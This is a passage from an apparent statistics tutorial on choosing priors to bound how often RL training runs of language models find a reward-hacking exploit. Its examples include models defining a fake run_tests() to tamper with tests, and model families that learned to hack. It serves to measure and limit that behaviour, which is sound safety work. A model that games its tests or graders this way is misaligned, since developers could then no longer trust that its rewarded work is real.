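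The approximation 3/n is poor for the small numbers of runs in RL experiments. After three runs without the exploit, it gives an upper bound of 1, which excludes nothing, while solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 exactly gives 0.63. After five runs the approximate and exact bounds are 0.60 and 0.45, and after ten they are 0.30 and 0.26.

A confidence limit of this kind needs no prior. It is the value of p at which n runs would have a 5% chance of all missing the exploit. The Bayesian upper bound from the uniform prior is nearly the same, because it uses n + 1 where the exact limit uses n. The uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one more run that misses the exploit.

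In their study of upper limits, Tuyl and colleagues found that, among the common non-informative priors, only the uniform and one proposed by Arnold Zellner conform to the rule. Both have a density that is positive and finite at p = 0. With many clean runs, the posterior depends only on the prior's shape very close to zero, where any prior with such a density behaves like a flat one. The Jeffreys density is infinite at zero, which lowers the bound to about 1.9/n.

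Tuyl and colleagues also object to using the rule to set three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future experiment. They would derive such limits from the predictive distribution. Under the uniform prior, when one long series of runs has no events, the chance of more than three events in a second series of the same length is about 1/16. Three is therefore slightly too low as a 95% limit, because the rule covers uncertainty about p but leaves out the chance variation in the new series.

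### How many clean runs are enough

The choice of prior also affects how much computing time a developer needs. Suppose every run so far has been clean, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that p is below some target. Besides the two defaults, the developer might consider Beta(1, 19), an informative prior with mean 0.05 that could come from earlier runs in related environments.

| Target | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(1, 19) |
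|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.5 | 4 runs | 3 runs | 0 runs |
| p below 0.2 | 13 runs | 9 runs | 0 runs |
| p below 0.1 | 28 runs | 18 runs | 10 runs |
| p below 0.05 | 58 runs | 38 runs | 40 runs |
| p below 0.01 | 298 runs | 191 runs | 280 runs |

At twelve GPU-hours per run, as in the running case, claiming that p is below 0.1 would take 336 GPU-hours under the uniform prior, 216 under Jeffreys and 120 under Beta(1, 19). With that last prior, the developer can claim that p is below 0.2 without training anything, so that claim rests entirely on the prior.

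Which prior in the table is most permissive depends on the target. Beta(1, 19) requires the fewest runs for targets down to 0.1. For a target of 0.01, it requires 89 more runs than the Jeffreys prior, even though its mean is a tenth of the Jeffreys mean. The Jeffreys prior has far more of its weight very close to zero, and once the target is strict enough, this outweighs the 19 imaginary clean runs in Beta(1, 19).

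These counts assume that no run hacks, but a recipe that meets the target may well produce an exploit. If p is really 0.05, half of what the target allows, the chance of 28 clean runs in a row is 24%. One exploit raises the total required under the uniform prior from 28 runs to 45. At the same p, the chance of a clean sequence is 40% for the 18 runs that Jeffreys requires and 60% for the ten that Beta(1, 19) requires, so a developer with a stronger prior can announce success more often, whether or not the prior is right.

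One way to examine such a claim is to work back from the decision to the prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking an expert whether the priors on the border between two decisions are plausible, which is easier than asking for a complete prior. For a developer with ten clean runs who wants to claim that p is below 0.1, the border within the family Beta(1, b) is at b = 18.4. The claim holds only if the developer's outside evidence is equivalent to more than about eighteen clean runs of this recipe, and a colleague can judge that without knowing beta distributions.

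### Conservative inputs and cautious answers

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that researchers should use outside evidence especially when a count is zero. They object that a symmetric default prior puts half its probability on p above 0.5, which nobody believes for most rare events. They recommend being candid over being conservative and support this with two medical examples.

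Winkler and colleagues first consider a contrast agent that radiologists have long used, which causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reaction. The observed fraction is zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Neither number seems a good basis for choosing between the agents. Using Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1, Winkler and colleagues get upper bounds anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%.

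They then build a prior from what a radiologist would know. Its mean is 0.15%, the risk of the old agent, and it gives a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, five times the old one. Beta(0.042, 27.96) meets both conditions and carries as much weight as data from 28 imaginary patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%. When they vary the prior's strength from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients and keep its mean at 0.15%, the upper bound never exceeds 0.4%.

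The second parameter choice deserves more suspicion than Winkler and colleagues give it. Beta(0.042, 27.96) puts about two thirds of its probability below a risk of one in a million. A radiologist who agreed to the mean and the 95% limit might well reject that, and after a zero count the posterior depends heavily on it. Winkler and colleagues make a related point when they show that Beta(1, b) and Beta(0.5, b) priors with the same mean can give very different answers. For example, Beta(1, 19) and Beta(0.5, 9.5) both have mean 0.05. After three runs without an exploit, their posterior means are 0.043 and 0.038, but their upper bounds are 0.127 and 0.145, so the prior with the lower estimate has the higher bound.

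Their other example is Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know the probability that she had the disorder. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how common the disorder is (1 in 250,000), how often the test detects it (0.999), and how often the test gives a false positive. The programme had no recorded false positives, so estimating the false-positive rate was a zero-count problem.

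The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at 3/13,000. Using this rate, Winkler and colleagues report a probability of 0.018 that Casey had the disorder, although their stated inputs give 0.017. Using the observed rate of zero would make the disorder certain. They preferred a Beta(1, 999) prior, based on information about the test and medical experts' advice. This prior gives a posterior mean of 1/14,000 and a probability of 0.053 that Casey had the disorder, about three times the probability from the seemingly cautious rule of three.

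Most of that difference comes from using a bound instead of a mean. The uniform prior's posterior mean is 1/13,002, which gives 0.049, so their informative prior changes little after 13,000 negatives. With ten runs, the prior also matters.

Suppose a lab's exploit monitor raised no alarm during ten honest runs and now raises one during a new run. Suppose also that 5% of the recipe's runs hack and that the monitor detects 90% of those. The lab must estimate the monitor's false-alarm rate from the ten honest runs. The probability that the new run is hacking is 17% if the lab uses the uniform prior's upper bound of 0.238 for that rate, 36% if it uses the uniform prior's mean, and 51% if it uses the Jeffreys prior's mean. The uniform prior gives a higher false-alarm rate than the Jeffreys prior, so a lab that chooses it out of caution is less likely to investigate.

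Safety engineers commonly call the uniform prior conservative. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. The paper estimates a component's failure probability as the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two, and calls the uniform prior behind this estimate "generally conservative".

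In one of their examples, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Assuming the sensors fail independently, they estimate a 1.1 in 100,000 chance that the car doesn't brake. The observed fractions alone would give 0.2 in 100,000, and the Jeffreys prior would give 0.6 in 100,000. The label is fair here because failures are rare and raising a sensor's estimated failure rate always raises the estimated risk.

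The uniform prior is not the most conservative choice for every estimate of p. After 3 of 3 hacked runs, it gives a lower p than the Jeffreys prior, 0.80 against 0.875. After 0 of 3, it gives a mean of 0.20 and an upper bound of 0.53, while the prior that is flat in the chance per step, Beta(1, 1/200), gives 0.25 and 0.63. Winkler and colleagues quote a 1997 paper in which Jovanovic and Levy call the uniform prior "most conservative", but Jovanovic and Levy considered only priors of the form Beta(1, b) with b of at least 1. Anyone who claims to use a worst-case prior has to state the set of priors in which it is the worst.

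Combining several bounds can also add pessimism. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying rule-of-three limits gives a result more pessimistic than its 5% label. Suppose three independent recipes each have ten clean runs, and a lab plans one more run of each. If the lab uses the uniform prior's 95% upper bound of 0.238 for every recipe, the chance of at least one exploit is 56%. The 95% upper bound on that chance, calculated from the three posteriors together, is 44%, and the posterior probability that the chance exceeds 56% is 0.6%. The predictive probability, which is the figure to use for planning, is 23%.

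### A lump of probability at zero

Continuous priors exclude p = 0 just as they exclude p = 1, yet a researcher may think that an exploit is out of reach, perhaps because the grader has no such flaw. Jeffreys thought this exclusion explained why the rule of succession seems to give general laws too little probability. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote his remark that the rule's answer "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1921, he and Dorothy Wrinch had proposed giving the general law its own share of prior probability. J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a formula in 1932.

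For training runs, the law is that no run of this recipe ever finds the exploit. Put half of the prior probability on p = 0 as a single lump, and spread the other half uniformly from 0 to 1. If p = 0, then n runs are certain to be clean. Under the uniform part every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so n clean runs have probability 1/(n + 1). The clean record is therefore n + 1 times as probable under the lump, and the posterior probability of p = 0 is

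$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose the prior puts probability 1/2 on a hack rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly between 0 and 1. After n runs without a hack, the probability that the rate is zero is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 80% after three runs. The next run can hack only if the rate is above zero, which has probability 1/(n + 2), and in that case the rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of a hack. The overall chance that the next run hacks is therefore 1/(n + 2)², which *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* also derives. After three clean runs this is 4%, compared with 20% from the uniform prior alone.

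For a lump of weight w, the chance that the next run hacks is

$$\frac{1-w}{(n+2)(nw+1)}.$$

Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Haldane's own version lacks the 1 − w in the numerator, probably through a typographical error. The weight has a large effect on the results after 0 of 3:

| Weight on p = 0 before the runs | Weight after 0 of 3 | Next run hacks | At least one of the next ten hacks | 95% upper bound on p |
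|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 71% | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 14% | 49% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4% | 14% | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.5% | 2% | 0 |

A single exploit removes the lump at zero, since no run can hack if p = 0. If three runs are clean and the fourth hacks, the posterior is Beta(2, 4) with or without the lump. The fourth run raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.33 under the uniform prior, and from 0.04 to 0.33 if the prior puts half its weight on zero.

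The same construction works at p = 1, for a loophole that every run finds. With half the weight there and the rest uniform, 3 of 3 gives an 80% chance that p = 1 and a 4% chance that the next run is clean. In 1933, Jeffreys proposed putting one third of the weight at each end and one third in between. The first clean run eliminates p = 1 and leaves equal weights on zero and on the uniform part, so 0 of 3 gives an 80% chance that p = 0 and a 4% chance that the next run finds the exploit. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider a quarter at each end and half in between, which changes these to 67% and 7%.

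Statisticians are still working on how to set up such priors. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024) credit Jeffreys with recognizing that a lump of prior probability may be needed when the count is 0 or n, and they propose a slightly different way of including one. They also defend the uniform prior among the continuous defaults, so they seem to regard the lump as a separate question from the shape of the rest of the prior.

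### What justifies a lump, and what it can hide

Putting a lump of prior probability at zero requires a reason, other than the clean runs, to think this recipe cannot reach the exploit. If the developers in the running case restored the original run_tests() before each check, defining a fake one would earn no reward, so training would not reinforce it. The size of the lump would then represent their confidence that the repair works. The probe penalty is a weaker reason for a lump, because Qwen3-4B attempts the hack before any training and the loophole stays open. The penalty can fail if the probe misses enough of the hacks.

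The weight on zero also has to allow for mistakes in the argument. A developer who thinks that one such repair in ten fails should put 0.9 on zero, however convincing this repair looks. The lump covers only the exploit that the repair addresses. Putting a lump on no run finding *any* exploit would amount to claiming that the environment has no flaws, and developers rarely have evidence for that.

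The rest of the prior matters too, because it describes p when the exploit is within reach. With half the prior weight on zero and the other half uniform, three runs without the exploit raise the weight on zero to 80%. If the other half is instead Beta(1, 19), because runs tend to find exploits of this kind rarely even when they are within reach, the weight on zero rises only to 54%. If a failed repair would leave the environment as it was when 3 of 3 runs hacked, the natural choice for the other half is Beta(4, 1), and the weight on zero rises to 97%. The 80% therefore depends on the assumption that a reachable exploit would often show up within three runs.

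Clean data, however much there is, cannot separate the lump from a rival that also predicts clean data. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that if two hypotheses both entail the observations, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them keeps its prior value. The paper's example, adapted from Karl Popper, compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are white". An observer who looks only in Raleigh can never favour one over the other on the evidence.

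A test programme of 200-step runs is in the position of that observer. "This recipe never reaches the exploit" and "this recipe reaches it only after step 200" both imply a clean record, and each clean run raises the probability of both by the same factor. If the developer's prior includes the first hypothesis and omits the second, all of that gain goes to the lump on the first. The resulting estimate of p may be correct for 200-step runs but dangerous to rely on for a 400-step run. Martin and colleagues take this as a reason to replace probabilities with a different measure of support, but a developer can also vary the length of training so that the two hypotheses make different predictions.

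A lump of prior probability at zero also makes the usual summaries less informative. With a weight of 0.9 on zero, the 95% upper bound after three clean runs is exactly 0, because more than 95% of the posterior probability lies there. With half the weight on zero, the same thing happens after 18 clean runs. The chance that the exploit is reachable is then still 5%, and if it is reachable, p has a posterior mean of 0.05 and an upper bound of 0.15, none of which can be read from a bound of zero. The savings in computing time can be just as misleading. With half the weight on zero, seven clean runs are enough to claim 95% confidence that p is below 0.1, compared with 28 under the uniform prior. The 21-run difference comes from the developer's prior belief that p may be zero.

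## Measuring how far a conclusion depends on the prior

The same three runs can support one conclusion under almost any prior and another only under a few, so a researcher has to name the conclusion before testing how much the prior matters. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, give an example with 75 trials. If 40 succeed, the prior is easy to choose, but if all 75 succeed, a careless choice can ruin the inference. The question being asked matters too. In another of their examples, 3,000 survey respondents are plenty to detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups, but far too few to detect a difference of less than one.

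For training runs, the conclusion is usually the posterior mean (which is also the chance that the next run hacks), an upper bound on p, the probability that p lies below some threshold, or a decision. A decision depends on the prior only if different priors give answers on opposite sides of the cutoff. Suppose a lab reviews a run by hand whenever its predicted chance of hacking exceeds 10%. If none of 3 earlier runs hacked, the next run's predicted chance is 20% under the uniform prior and 12.5% under the Jeffreys prior, so the lab reviews it either way. With a 15% cutoff, the lab would review it only under the uniform prior.

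### Several named priors side by side

The easiest test is to repeat the calculation with a few priors and report all the answers. The list should include priors that people in the argument hold, on both sides of the default. The list below has the uniform and Jeffreys priors and two from earlier examples. Beta(1, 1/200) is flat in the chance of discovery per step, and under it we would expect most runs to hack. Beta(1, 19) suits someone who has reason to think such exploits are rare.

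| Prior | 0 of 3: mean | 0 of 3: p below 0.5 | 0 of 3: p below 0.1 | 1 of 3: mean | 1 of 3: p below 0.5 | 1 of 3: p below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1/200) | 0.25 | 88% | 27% | 0.50 | 50% | 3% |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 94% | 34% | 0.40 | 69% | 5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.125 | 97% | 59% | 0.375 | 71% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.04 | over 99.9% | 90% | 0.09 | over 99.9% | 66% |

After three runs with no exploit, all four priors make it very likely that p is below 0.5. They disagree about whether p is below 0.1, and even the uniform and Jeffreys priors put the probability of that on opposite sides of one half. After one exploit in three runs, the first three priors agree that p is probably not below 0.1, while Beta(1, 19) still gives a two-thirds probability that it is. That prior is equivalent to 20 imaginary runs, which outweigh the three real ones, so a conclusion based only on this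 row mostly reflects the prior.

A table like this takes minutes to make, and readers who hold one of the listed priors can find their row. But the researcher chooses which priors to include. A table with only the uniform, Jeffreys and neutral priors would show similar estimates after exploits in 1 of 3 runs, and would leave out every prior that gives a substantially different estimate.

### Every beta prior of a given strength

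Instead of choosing rows, a researcher can fix only the prior sample size, s, and let the prior mean, t, take every value between 0 and 1. The set then contains every Beta(st, s(1 − t)). This is the *imprecise beta model*, which the statistician Peter Walley introduced in 1991. After k of n runs hack, the posterior mean from one member of the set is (k + st)/(n + s), so across the whole set it runs from

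$$\frac{k}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

At the lower end all s imaginary runs are clean, and at the upper end all of them are hacked.

| Runs hacked | Uniform prior | Range with s = 1 | Range with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.17 |

The upper end for 0 of 3 with s = 2 is the posterior Beta(2, 3), which the uniform prior also gives after 1 of 3. A researcher who wants to cover every prior worth two runs therefore has to allow that three runs without an exploit may justify no more confidence than one exploit in three runs would under the uniform prior.

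The width of the range is s/(n + s), whatever the count. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, interprets s as the number of observations needed to halve the width, from 1 before any runs to 1/2 after s runs. This suggests choosing s by asking a developer who starts out nearly certain that a recipe hacks how many clean runs in a row would lower their estimate to one half, and setting s to the answer.

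Bernard argues for s = 1 or 2 because the set should contain the usual default priors without becoming too wide to use. As s falls to zero, the set shrinks to the Haldane prior, under which estimates change too quickly with data. As s grows without limit, data no longer change the estimates. With s = 1, the set includes the Jeffreys prior and reproduces the classical limits. Its highest 95% upper bound after exploits in 0 of 3 runs is 0.63, the exact confidence limit. Including the uniform prior requires s = 2. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2.

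Engineers have argued for larger values of s. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, studied systems with redundant components that can fail together. In their example, none of the 36 failure events involved three of the four components at once. The estimated share of such events was 0.3% with a prior built around an analyst's expectations and 2.5% with a uniform prior, and they call this kind of variation "somewhat alarming". They consider values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable for that problem. With s = 10, finding no exploits in three training runs gives a range of 0 to 0.77 for the chance of an exploit, which is too wide to be very informative.

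Troffaes and colleagues also let the analyst limit the prior mean t and give a range for the prior strength s. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) similarly works with sets of beta priors that differ in both mean and strength. Suppose a developer will say only that the prior mean is between 0.05 and 0.5 and that the prior carries as much weight as one to ten runs. The posterior mean is then between 0.01 and 0.38 if 0 of 3 runs find an exploit, and between 0.12 and 0.46 if 1 of 3 does.

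Unlike a list of priors, the imprecise beta model extends to more than two outcomes, as the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, without the answer depending on how the researcher groups the outcomes. Walley sought this property in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, using the example of drawing coloured marbles from a bag of unknown contents. Lee's *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* recomputes the case where one of six marbles is red. A uniform prior gives the next marble a 0.20, 0.25 or 0.33 chance of being red, depending on how the colours are divided into categories. The set of priors with s = 2 gives 0.125 to 0.375 for every division. For the ten runs in the *hacktrace* table, the same set gives 0.58 to 0.75 whether or not the researcher merges the two collapsed runs with the honest one. The researcher still has to decide whether a collapsed run counts as hacked. If it does, the range becomes 0.75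 to 0.92.

The ranges are often too wide to act on. The lower end of the range for the mean is still 0 after any number of clean runs, and the range for the probability of a claim about p can be even wider. With s = 2 and no exploits in 3 runs, the probability that p is below 0.1 is anywhere from 5% to 100%. The range can stay wide even with more data. In Bernard's example with no events in 100 observations and s = 1, the probability that the rate is above 0.001 still runs from 0 to 0.905, because 100 clean observations provide little evidence about a threshold that low.

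The model can also fail completely when the researcher can't be sure which runs hacked. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that with imperfect observation, the data may do nothing to narrow the range of estimates from a set of priors like this one. Suppose the exploit detector misses 1% of hacked runs. If every run hacks, the probability that three runs all look clean is one in a million. That probability isn't zero, and the set contains priors concentrated tightly enough near p = 1 to outweigh it, so the upper end of the range stays at 1 however many runs look clean. With a perfect detector, a single clean run would rule out p = 1, and the problem would not arise.

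Piatti and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to start from somewhat stronger beliefs. A slightly stronger prior is enough here. If the developer caps the prior mean at 0.95 and keeps s = 2, the upper end after 0 of 3 is 0.39, compared with 0.38 for a perfect detector.

### Contaminated priors

The imprecise beta model contains only beta priors. A researcher who mostly trusts one prior, but not its exact shape, can mix it with an arbitrary one. A *contaminated prior* gives weight 1 − ε to the trusted prior and weight ε to any distribution at all. The statistician James Berger did much of the early work on such sets. With L(p) for the likelihood and π(p) for the trusted prior, the lowest posterior probability of a claim A is

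$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\int_A L(p)\,\pi(p)\,dp}{(1-\varepsilon)\int_0^1 L(p)\,\pi(p)\,dp+\varepsilon\,\sup_{p\notin A}L(p)}.$$

Lecture notes from NC State (2022) give this formula and the matching one for the highest probability, which adds ε times the largest likelihood inside A to both the numerator and the denominator. In the worst case, all the weight ε sits on the value of p that fits the runs best among those that contradict the claim.

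This example uses a uniform prior, ε = 0.1, and the claim that p is below 0.1. If none of 3 runs finds an exploit, the best-fitting value of p outside the claim is 0.1, with likelihood 0.9³ = 0.729. The lowest posterior probability of the claim is therefore (0.9 × 0.086) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.729), or about 26%.

| Claim and runs | Uniform prior | Imprecise beta, s = 2 | Uniform with 10% contamination |
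|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.5, after 0 of 3 | 94% | 69% to 100% | 89% to 96% |
| p below 0.1, after 0 of 3 | 34% | 5% to 100% | 26% to 55% |
| p below 0.5, after 1 of 3 | 69% | 31% to 94% | 59% to 74% |
| p below 0.1, after 1 of 3 | 5% | 0.4% to 34% | 4% to 14% |

The contaminated ranges are narrower because 90% of the weight stays on the uniform prior. This is also a weakness of the method, because a reader who rejects the uniform prior has no reason to accept a range built around it. There is also no obvious reason to set ε at 10%. At ε = 1 the prior could be anything, so the posterior could be too, and the researcher would learn nothing from the runs.

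### Conservative Bayesian inference

Software engineers who certify safety systems often have evidence for a few statements about a failure rate but not for a whole distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only those statements. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that evidence from before the tests has to justify them. Of the priors that satisfy the statements, the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim. A robust analysis reports both ends of the range of results to show how sensitive the answer is to the prior, while a conservative analysis reports the worst end so that engineers can judge whether it is acceptable.

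Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the case where the claim is that the next m trials will all succeed. Translated to training runs, the developer divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and states the probability wᵢ that p lies in interval i. Nothing is assumed about how the probability is spread inside an interval. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst case can be found by putting each wᵢ on a single point xᵢ. After k hacks in n runs, the lowest probability that the next m runs are all clean is therefore

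$$\phi^*=\min_{x_i}\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{k}(1-x_i)^{n-k+m}}{\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{k}(1-x_i)^{n-k}}.$$

If no run hacked, the theorem says where the points go. There is a value y* such that intervals below it put their probability at their upper edge, intervals above it put theirs at their lower edge, and the interval containing y* puts its probability at y*. The value satisfies

$$\phi^*=(1-y^*)^m\,\frac{n+m}{n}.$$

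The worst-case prior puts all its probability as close to y*, the most damaging value of p, as the intervals allow. A much higher p would probably have produced a hack already, and a much lower one would make future hacks unlikely.

Suppose a developer keeps only three facts from the uniform prior: p is below 0.1 with probability 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, and above 0.5 with probability 0.5. If 0 of 3 runs hack, the worst prior consistent with these facts concentrates the three probabilities at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.507. The probability that the next run hacks is then 0.34, compared with 0.20 under the full uniform prior. If 1 of 3 runs hacks, the worst prior concentrates them at p = 0, 0.5 and 0.74, and the probability is 0.58, compared with 0.40.

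Nobody believes that p can take only three exact values, as these priors imply. Salako and Muhammad reply that these are the least favourable priors consistent with the beliefs the assessor was willing to state, and that they don't represent the assessor's actual beliefs.

In their main example, safety software must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. The more cautious method keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. It requires 46,861 demands without failure. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 respectively.

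A single hack can also make the method useless. If the developer above had stated only the probability that p is below 0.1, the worst case after 1 hack in 3 runs would be a certain hack on the next run. The lower interval's probability could all sit at p = 0, which the hack rules out, and the rest could sit arbitrarily close to 1. The same would be true after 1 hack in 1,000 runs. With three intervals, the worst-case chance of a hack can fall, but never below 0.5, the upper edge of the middle interval. Putting a lump of probability at zero doesn't help, since the first hack removes it. Salako and Muhammad regard such results as accurately reflecting how little the assessor was willing to assume. The remedy is to state beliefs about finer intervals, if there is evidence for them.

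The right intervals for stating the prior depend on the claim. If a developer states only that p has a 0.1 probability of being below 0.1, confidence that p is below 0.1 may never rise. In the worst case, all the probability sits just below and just above 0.1, where clean runs are about equally likely, so confidence stays at 10% however many clean runs follow. The same statement still limits the chance that the next run hacks, which is at most 0.34 after three runs with no hacks.

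Like the binomial, these calculations assume that runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may be correlated, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the conservative answer substantially. Runs that share a fine-tuned checkpoint are an obvious example of runs that may be correlated.

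### The prior that would just support the claim

A researcher can also begin with the claim and solve for the prior. For "p is below 0.1 with 95% probability" after 0 of 3, a Beta(1, b) prior gives the posterior Beta(1, b + 3), and the claim holds if

$$0.9^{\,b+3}\le 0.05,$$

so b must be at least 25.4. The uniform prior has b = 1, which means that the developer needs outside evidence equivalent to about 24 more clean runs of this recipe. This *tipping point* is a borderline prior of the kind proposed in *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors*, and the same calculation works after a mixed count.

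| Claim at 95% | b needed after 0 of 3 | b needed after 1 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| p below 0.2 | 10.4 | 18.8 |
| p below 0.1 | 25.4 | 42.5 |

After 0 exploits in 3 runs, the claim that p is below 0.5 falls short of 95% probability under the uniform prior by about a third of an imaginary exploit-free run, which is too small a gap to argue over. The claim that p is below 0.1 falls short by about 24 such runs, and anyone making it has to explain where that much evidence would come from.

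The tipping point is easy to compute and discuss, but it depends on the family of priors. After 0 exploits in 3 runs, the tipping point for concluding that p is below 0.1 is b = 15.5 with a Beta(1/2, b) prior. With a prior that puts a lump of probability at zero and spreads the rest uniformly, the lump needs a weight of 75%. A colleague may reject a prior worth 25 clean runs and still accept a three-in-four chance that a repair has closed the loophole, so it makes sense to compute the tipping point for whichever form matches the evidence. A developer who wants to make the claim can also use the calculation to find which prior to profess, so someone with no stake in the result should judge whether that prior is plausible.

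### More runs or more argument

If every prior that anyone holds leads to the same decision, neither is needed. Otherwise the choice depends on how many runs would settle the disagreement and how likely they are to do so. For the claim that p is below 0.1 with 95% probability, the number of clean runs required, with no hacks, is:

| Priors covered | Clean runs needed | GPU-hours at 12 per run |
|---|---|---|
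| Beta(1, 19) | 10 | 120 |
| Uniform | 28 | 336 |
| Every beta prior with s = 1 | 29 | 348 |
| Every beta prior with s = 2 | 45 | 540 |
| Uniform with 10% contamination | 46 | 552 |
| Three probabilities taken from the uniform prior | 80 | 960 |

The last row keeps only the uniform prior's probabilities for p below 0.02, between 0.02 and 0.1, and above 0.1.

For a weak claim, more runs are usually the better choice. After 0 exploits in 3 runs, one more clean run would put p below 0.5 with at least 95% probability under the uniform prior. Even under that prior, the run has an 80% chance of being clean. Its twelve GPU-hours probably cost less than the staff time needed to discuss the prior. With s = 2, five more clean runs would also halve the width of the posterior mean's range, from 0.40 to 0.20.

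After three runs with no exploits, claiming that p is below 0.1 requires 25 more clean runs under the uniform prior, which gives only a 14% chance of getting them. Beta(1, 19) requires seven more and gives a 76% chance. The difference is 18 runs, or 216 GPU-hours, so records from related environments are worth collecting if they exist. If they don't, the choice between the priors is only a matter of taste, and the developer should either train more runs or make a weaker claim.

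After one exploit in three runs, the developer should drop the claim that p is below 0.1. Under the uniform prior, supporting the claim would take 42 more runs without an exploit, and the chance that all 42 would be clean is 0.6%. A prior that supported the claim despite the exploit would have to be equivalent to more than 40 clean runs of the same recipe. Changing the recipe is a better use of computing time than running it again.

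## Building an informative prior from related environments

With the prior Beta(1, 19), claiming that p is below 0.1 took 10 clean runs instead of 28. This reduction is justified only if evidence supports the prior's 20 imaginary runs, and the obvious candidate is a record of earlier training in other environments. To build a prior from that record, a researcher has to decide which environments to include and how much weight to give each of their runs when estimating p for the new recipe. The choice of weight usually has the larger effect.

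### Which environments are relevant

A *source environment*, one whose runs go into the prior, is relevant if the factors that determine p were similar there. The model is the clearest example. Golechha and colleagues found that every Olmo run learned to hack and no GPT-OSS run did, so a prior built on the wrong family would have been badly misleading. The RL algorithm also matters because it determines how far one rewarded exploit moves the weights. GRPO, for example, reinforces a hack much more strongly when it is the only success in its group than when it is one of many. The type of reward determines what there is to exploit. A model can tamper with tests, but to exploit a language-model judge it has to write text that the judge wrongly accepts.

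The starting model should also sample the exploit about as often in the source environment as in the new one, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. Finally, the runs should be equally long, though a researcher can often correct for a difference in length. If the logs show when hacking began, a 400-step source run that began hacking at step 350 counts as clean for a 200-step recipe. A clean source run that stopped at step 100 can't be adjusted this way, because it might have started hacking at step 150.

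Even after this selection, researchers do not expect all the environments to share one p. They usually assume that the environments are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any counts, they could not say which environment has the higher p. The probabilities may differ widely, but researchers treat them as draws from one distribution. The assumption fails if they know that the new grader has a patch the old ones lacked, because the new p is probably lower. AM207, a set of course notes on Bayesian statistics, describes a middle case in which groups of experiments come from different laboratories. Experiments are then exchangeable only within a laboratory, and each laboratory needs its own distribution. For training runs, the groups could be model families.

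### Counting source runs at a discount

The simplest method treats every source run as a run of the new recipe. If K of N source runs found the exploit, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1 + K, 1 + N − K). This assumes that the source and new recipes have exactly the same p, which is much stronger than assuming exchangeability.

A *power prior*, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, weakens the assumption by raising the likelihood of the source runs to a power δ between 0 and 1. The exponents of p and 1 − p are multiplied by δ, so a starting prior Beta(a₀, b₀) becomes

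$$\text{Beta}\big(a_0+\delta K,\;\; b_0+\delta (N-K)\big).$$

Each source run counts as a fraction δ of a run in the target environment. The researcher ignores the source at δ = 0 and pools it in full at δ = 1. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, gives the approximate prior sample size as δN for N source runs and allows a separate δ for each source.

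Take the ten unmonitored runs on each of the two problem sets of Wong and colleagues, 16 of which hacked. A developer who wants a prior for the same model and loophole on a third problem set, starting from the uniform prior, would get:

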